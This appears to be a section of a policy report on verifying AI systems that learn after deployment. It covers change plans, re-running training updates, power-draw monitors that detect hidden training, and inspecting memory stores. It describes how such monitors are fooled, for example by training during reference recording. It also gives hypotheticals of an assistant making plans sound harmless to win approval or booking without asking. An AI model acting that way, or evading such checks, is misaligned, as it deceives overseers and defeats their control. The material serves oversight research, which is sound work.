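The main objection to change plans is that they were developed for devices with narrow uses. Software that detects blood clots gives one kind of answer, and its manufacturer can measure how many clots it misses before and after retraining. A general-purpose assistant does thousands of jobs, so nobody can list in advance what it might learn.

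Considerable evidence supports this objection. The number of FDA plans rose sharply in 2024, but Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that they were concentrated in heart and radiology devices. Akhtyamov's gate chose among a few possible edits, whereas a language model that writes its own instructions could propose kinds of changes that no designer had considered. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

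One reply is that a plan has to foresee only the limits of a change, not its content. The manufacturer of the clot software doesn't know which weights retraining will alter either, but it knows which data retraining may use, which tests the new version has to pass, and what happens if it fails. The office assistant may learn thousands of unpredictable facts about expense forms and meeting rooms, and the tool claim can still hold as long as the assistant does not become more persistent or start to act unasked.

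This reply works only if the chosen measures capture what matters. Akhtyamov concedes that the gate protects against silent drift only where someone measures the quality that gets worse. An assistant might stay within every limit in clause 5 and still learn to get approval by making its plans sound more harmless than they are, and the tests would record that it had asked. González and colleagues point out that even for radiology, the rules do not define what counts as better or worse performance, and manufacturers have to decide in advance how to weigh a gain for one group of patients against a loss for another.

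Developers can also make a general-purpose system's changes more foreseeable by allowing fewer of them. The model plan fixes the tools, the permissions and the harness, and excludes long tasks from training. These restrictions give up some of the benefits of learning, especially for customers who want the assistant to take over whole projects. But if a developer can't accept them because the product has to learn to work alone for hours, the product is an agent, and declaring it a tool would be wrong from the start.

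The objection therefore rules out a change plan that promises general safety, because no list of tests could support that promise. It does less damage to a plan that claims only that the system remains a tool, provided that the system has limited tools and permissions and someone can trace its changes. If a developer cannot say what the system's update rule may alter, or cannot measure the result, the sensible course is to freeze the system and declare each new version.

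## Checking a declaration against what the system learns

A change plan requires a developer to keep fingerprints, logs and old versions, but an inspector still has to check whether those records match the system people use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this kind of problem into checking whether the developer did what it declared and checking whether it did anything else. They write about treaties between states and training on thousands of chips. Most of their methods would also suit a regulator inspecting a company, although they warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

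### Fingerprints, logs and training history

Comparing fingerprints shows whether a file is the declared checkpoint, but not whether that file is the one used to answer users. To test this, an inspector can take a random sample of logged requests, run them again on the declared checkpoint and compare the answers. But random word choices and small rounding differences on the chip can change an answer even if the model is the same. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles with a remedy for each, for example recording the random numbers used, and conclude that exactly repeatable inference looks feasible.

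A log with chained fingerprints exposes deleted or reordered entries, but not an update that the developer never logged. One proposal would have the chips sign a certificate for every job and keep a secure count of the certificates. If the count is 500 and the developer hands over 498, two jobs are missing. The method depends on chips that their owner can't tamper with, and the record so far is poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type.

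Employees are another source of evidence. The GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, any of whom might notice a training run missing from the log. They are less likely to know what a system has written in its own notes.

Baker and colleagues also suggest, among other possible constraints for catching false declarations, that a model used for large-scale inference should have a declared training history. For a model that keeps learning, this would require an unbroken chain of declared updates from the release checkpoint to the version in use. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking a provider's training, uses a similar chain from the declared starting checkpoint to the finished one. A version in service that is missing from the chain would be evidence of undeclared training.

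A training history can also help explain a failure. Tests might show that a model is easy to misuse without showing whether its safeguards were weak from the start or later fine-tuning removed them. For services with personal weights, the rule would have to name adapters explicitly. Otherwise, a service could provide a complete history of its main weights while leaving out the 100,000 adapters that share them.

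### Re-running an update

An inspector can check a link in the chain by repeating part of the training:

1. The developer divides the update into segments of, say, 100 training steps and saves the training state at each boundary.
2. It gives the inspector a fingerprint that covers all the saved states.
3. The inspector draws a few segments at random.
4. For each one, the inspector loads the first state and repeats the steps with the recorded data, rewards, code and random numbers.
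5. The inspector compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved at the end of the segment.

In *SciCheck* (2026), the random draw depends on a number that does not exist until the developer has handed over the fingerprint, so the developer can't prepare only the segments that the inspector will examine. The software computes this single fingerprint with a Merkle tree, combining the fingerprints of the saved states in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one is left. Changing any saved state would change the final fingerprint.

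An honest re-run does not give exactly the same weights, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Even a tiny difference produces a completely different fingerprint, so the inspector has to compare the weights themselves. *SciCheck* measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

d = |θ′ − θ₁| / |θ₁ − θ₀|

where θ₀ stands for the weights at the start, θ₁ for the declared weights at the end, and θ′ for the result of the re-run. Suppose a model has two weights, which moved from (1.00, 2.00) to (1.03, 2.04), a distance of 0.05. If the re-run ends at (1.0301, 2.0399), d is about 0.003, which rounding could explain. If it ends at (1.03, 2.00), d is 0.8, so the declared data and rewards did not produce the declared weights. The cut-off between the two has to come from honest runs on the same hardware.

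If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 5% false segments and 60 checks, the chance is about 95%. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, it falls to about 6%. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a developer who routinely departs from the declaration, but they will probably miss a single bad batch.

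Re-running also needs more storage than rollback. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight, and a re-run needs both to reproduce the next step. For a model with 32 billion weights, these could add 256 gigabytes to a 64-gigabyte checkpoint. Saving the full training state for each of 432 updates would take about 138 terabytes, compared with 28 for the weights alone. *SciCheck* avoids most of this storage by letting the developer delete everything outside the drawn segments after the draw.

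A close match still isn't proof, because a dishonest developer might construct a record that re-runs correctly but does not describe the actual training. Baker and colleagues propose further constraints to make this impractical, such as a random order for the training data, but say it is unclear which constraints would be enough.

### Why live user data makes this harder

When a model learns from its users' reactions, an inspector can repeat the calculation to check that the recorded reactions lead to the new weights. This does not show that anyone had those reactions, so a developer could invent approving users. Customers could help by keeping their own logs and producing them on request, as Baker and colleagues suggest for larger organisations.

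Random ordering also works less well. In online reinforcement learning, the model produces its later training data after earlier data have changed its weights, so nobody can shuffle the whole history in advance. A loop like Cursor's may allow a partial solution in which the inspector supplies a random order for the conversations within each batch, though not across batches.

The conversations may also contain medical details or a customer's unpublished code. Some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept, which would rule out a later re-run. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days, storing it in the owner's country, or keeping only a sample. The inspector could choose the sample from fingerprints, without seeing the conversations. The re-run could take place on a computer that both sides have secured and that releases only a small result, such as a pass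 or a fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computers of this kind "a tall order" between rival states. A company and its regulator would probably find it easier to agree on one. Storing usage data is a minor expense, adding roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with re-running. Suppose an update used 1,000 conversations and users later delete 50 of them. The developer can keep fingerprints of the deleted conversations but can't train on fingerprints, so the re-run will no longer closely match the original update. An inspector who accepts a larger mismatch for this reason might also accept an update in which the developer had replaced 50 conversations with others.

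The practical answer is to check soon after each update. For the five-hour loop, the inspector could draw and re-run segments within a day, after which the developer could delete the data on its normal schedule. However, if the system causes harm six months later, investigators will have the earlier results but will not be able to re-run any other part of the training.

### How hardware signals separate training from serving

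Re-running the updates in the log checks only those updates. To find training that a developer left out, an inspector can measure what the chips are doing.

Serving users only runs the model forwards. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the changes to the weights, and then an optimizer update, which applies them. According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. It mainly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly with every update.

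Two studies from 2026 trained classifiers to recognise such patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training, so a check of 1,000 serving chips might produce 30 false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs to distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

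Both classifiers did much worse against some attempts to disguise training. In the hardest case, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, depending on the model, although an additional rule raised the latter to at least 98%. The results suggest that a classifier is most reliable against tricks its designers have anticipated. Another weakness is that the chips' own readings pass through software the operator controls. An inspector's sensor avoids this but needs physical access to the machine.

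#### A monitor that knows only the declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on declared work. It raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of hidden training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters, and used part of the recordings of the chip serving and standing idle to train the detector and the rest to set the threshold for an unusual reading.

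On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes that the recording captured in full. They lasted between five seconds and four minutes. In 47 of them an alarm was already active when the training began, and for the rest the median delay was 3 seconds.

The monitor also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised no alarms while the chip was serving requests, which lasted less than half an hour. A test that short is statistically compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each busy chip.

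The experiment was also limited to one small model on one chip, and nobody adapted the hidden training to evade the detector. It did not include the kind of disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies. In a further check, a detector using a reference made from a few minutes of serving flagged 29% of the same kind of serving on other days, so an inspector would have to record over several sessions. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training, since the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI calculations.

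#### Measuring a whole site

Sensors on every chip would be expensive, but measurements from further away reveal less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish it from other industrial users. The traffic that carries weight updates stays on the site's internal network. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole data centre, but tests this only on simulated data.

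### When the declared work includes training

The monitor's reliability depends on its reference. Kimpson tested what happens if an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording that reference. Training during the part that sets the threshold raises the threshold until later training falls below it. Training during the other part makes the detector classify training as normal. In both cases the monitor came to miss hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work, so the inspector would have seen nothing wrong.

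A monitor can also be blinded by accident. When one part of the reference contained a kind of declared work that was missing from the other, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm. An inspector can guard against this by running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, while the accidentally blinded one flagged only 0.17%. However, a monitor that flags plain training may still miss better-hidden training, so the test has to resemble the training the inspector is worried about.

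If a system may learn while it serves, the monitor probably could not tell permitted updates from forbidden ones, even if everyone were honest. This is an inference, since Kimpson did not test such a system. An accurate reference would include training, because training is part of the system's declared work, and the monitor could then miss forbidden updates. If the inspector left training out of the reference, every permitted update would set off an alarm. The monitor might still distinguish a small adapter update from the retraining of a whole model, because some kinds of hidden training stayed detectable for longer than others as the reference became more corrupt.

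Even a perfect training detector could not answer the question about agency. The arithmetic is the same whether an update rewards an assistant for asking permission or for not asking, and the chips would draw about the same current. Only the data and rewards show the difference, and the inspector has to get those from the log.

#### Separate machines

A developer could restore part of the check by never training on the machines that serve users. The reference for those machines would then contain only serving and idle time, as in Kimpson's main experiment, and any training on them would be undeclared.

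On the training machines, the inspector would rely on re-running the declared work and on compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as keeping a register of what the chips did and showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power meter recordings to derive an upper bound on hidden computation, and Kimpson reports that the bound becomes much tighter once the inspector can re-run the declared work.

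This accounting works better for large training runs than for small ones. The five-hour loop with 32 billion active parameters needed about 22 H100 chips, or 110 chip-hours per cycle. If the declared update accounted for 100 of those chip-hours, the remaining ten would be enough, at the same speed, to train a month of personal adapters for about 3,600 users with 8-billion-parameter models. Baker and colleagues accept margins of this size because they are looking for violations that take thousands of chips several months.

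#### Fixed update windows

A developer with only one set of machines could train at fixed times instead, for example in the first hour of every five. During the other four hours, the monitor would use a reference recorded without training, and any alarm would need an explanation. During the training hour, the inspector would have to rely on re-running and on the chip-hours used. Serving would have to stop or move elsewhere for that hour, which a small company might find costly.

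Fixed windows suit a loop that trains on batches, but not a system that updates its weights after every conversation, or test-time training, which adjusts the model before each answer. Separate machines could work for updates after each conversation but would slow test-time training. No one appears to have tested either arrangement on a system that learns from use.

### Inspecting an external store

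Hardware signals are unlikely to show what a system writes in an external store. When an assistant saves a lesson, its chips generate a few sentences just as they would for a reply, and another computer writes them to a database. When the assistant uses the lesson later, its prompt is slightly longer. Both steps are part of serving, so their hardware signals look like those of any other serving. A meter might show that an assistant has started to work at night, but not which note led it to do so. None of the three hardware studies examined stores, so this conclusion is inferred from how stores work. The methods below are adapted from tools for checking training, and how well they work on stores is also still unknown.

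#### A log that only grows

The harness could record every addition, change and deletion in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never alters old ones. The model should be able to write to the store only through the harness. Otherwise an agent that saves lessons in many files, as OpenClaw did, could leave the log incomplete.

The log would also preserve entries that have been removed from the store. If an assistant wrote "don't ask before booking" in March, acted on it for a month and then replaced it, an inspector reading the store in May would not find the entry, but the log would still contain it. For privacy, the developer could delete the text at a user's request and keep only its fingerprint and date. The inspector would then know that an entry had existed but not what it contained.

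#### Samples that the developer cannot tidy up

The developer of a service with 100,000 memory stores could combine their fingerprints in a Merkle tree, as *SciCheck* does with training states, and send the final fingerprint to the inspector each day. The inspector would choose some stores at random. To prove that a store is unchanged, the developer would have to supply only 17 other fingerprints, since 17 rounds of pairing are enough for up to 131,072 stores. The developer could not alter a store undetected after learning that the inspector had picked it.

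As with spot checks of training, a random sample can miss rare cases. If one store in 1,000 contains an instruction to ignore refusals, a sample of 300 will miss all such stores about 74% of the time. The inspector should also pick stores that have grown unusually fast or belong to the assistants that act most often. To protect users' privacy, a program on a secured computer could search the chosen stores for saved code and entries about approval, and report only how many it finds.

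#### Replay with the store removed

Before-and-after tests measure how much a store changes behaviour on average, while a replay can explain a single action. Suppose an office assistant booked a flight without asking. The inspector restores the weights, the harness and the store as they were at that moment, and supplies the recorded responses from websites and other tools. If the assistant books the flight again, the declared parts are enough to explain what it did. If it does not, a record may be wrong or the assistant may have had a memory the developer did not declare.

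The inspector then repeats the request with the store removed. If the assistant now asks for approval, the store caused it to skip that step before. To find the entry responsible, the inspector can restore half of the remaining candidates in each run. If only one of 64 entries is responsible, six further runs are enough. The search takes longer if the behavior depends on several entries together.

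Replay requires repeatable inference. Even then, once the assistant takes a step that differs from the original run, the recorded website responses no longer fit what it is doing. The inspector can see where the two runs diverge but not what would have happened next.

### Learning on users' own machines

All these checks need someone who keeps the records and will show them. When people download an open-weight model and fine-tune it at home, or run an agent that saves notes on their laptop, the developer may not know that the system has changed.

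Rahman and Tajdari note that AI governance proposals generally do not cover consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing because checking it would mean intruding on people's own computers, and they see some merit in this gap because it limits government overreach. The technical results are also weaker. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on a single consumer chip and tested it on data-centre chips, its accuracy often fell below 50%.

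A published fingerprint of the released weights lets anyone with a copy check whether it still matches. A mismatch does not show what changed, and even harmless rounding of the weights causes one. An open-source agent could log what it learns by default, but its user can edit the program to turn the log off. A company that runs an open model on its own servers is easier to inspect because it has administrators and records, and a regulator could require it to keep the same logs as a commercial service.

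A developer can declare the released checkpoint with learning switched off and explain what the learning feature does. It cannot vouch for a copy that has spent a year learning on a private user's computer, so to be honest it should state that the declaration does not cover such copies.

### What an inspector can check for each kind of learning

The checks in the first column depend on the developer or owner cooperating and keeping records. The second column lists methods that still need development or testing on systems that learn from use.

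| Kind of learning | Possible now | Possible in principle | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights that learn from live use | Compare saved versions with their fingerprints; test them against the baseline | Re-run sampled updates; monitor serving machines that never train | Prove from a re-run that users' reactions were genuine; rule out small amounts of hidden training |
| Separate weights for each user | Test a sample of adapters | Re-run sampled updates before users delete their data | Test every adapter thoroughly |
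| Temporary training before each answer | Review the declared procedure and code | Re-run a sample of answers, including the training | Use a training alarm to tell permitted training from forbidden training |
| User memory and written lessons | Read sampled stores; test the system with its store emptied | Keep a complete append-only log; replay single actions without the store | Detect a new note from hardware signals |
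| Self-written skills and changes to the harness | Compare the code with the released version; run it in a sandbox | Log every change; replay actions with the old code | Foresee everything that saved code will do |
| Retrieval from documents the system adds | List the added documents | Replay requests without them | Undo what the system has already done because of them |
| Learning on users' machines, including open weights | Examine copies that their owners hand over | Read local logs, if the owner has left them intact | See versions that nobody reports |
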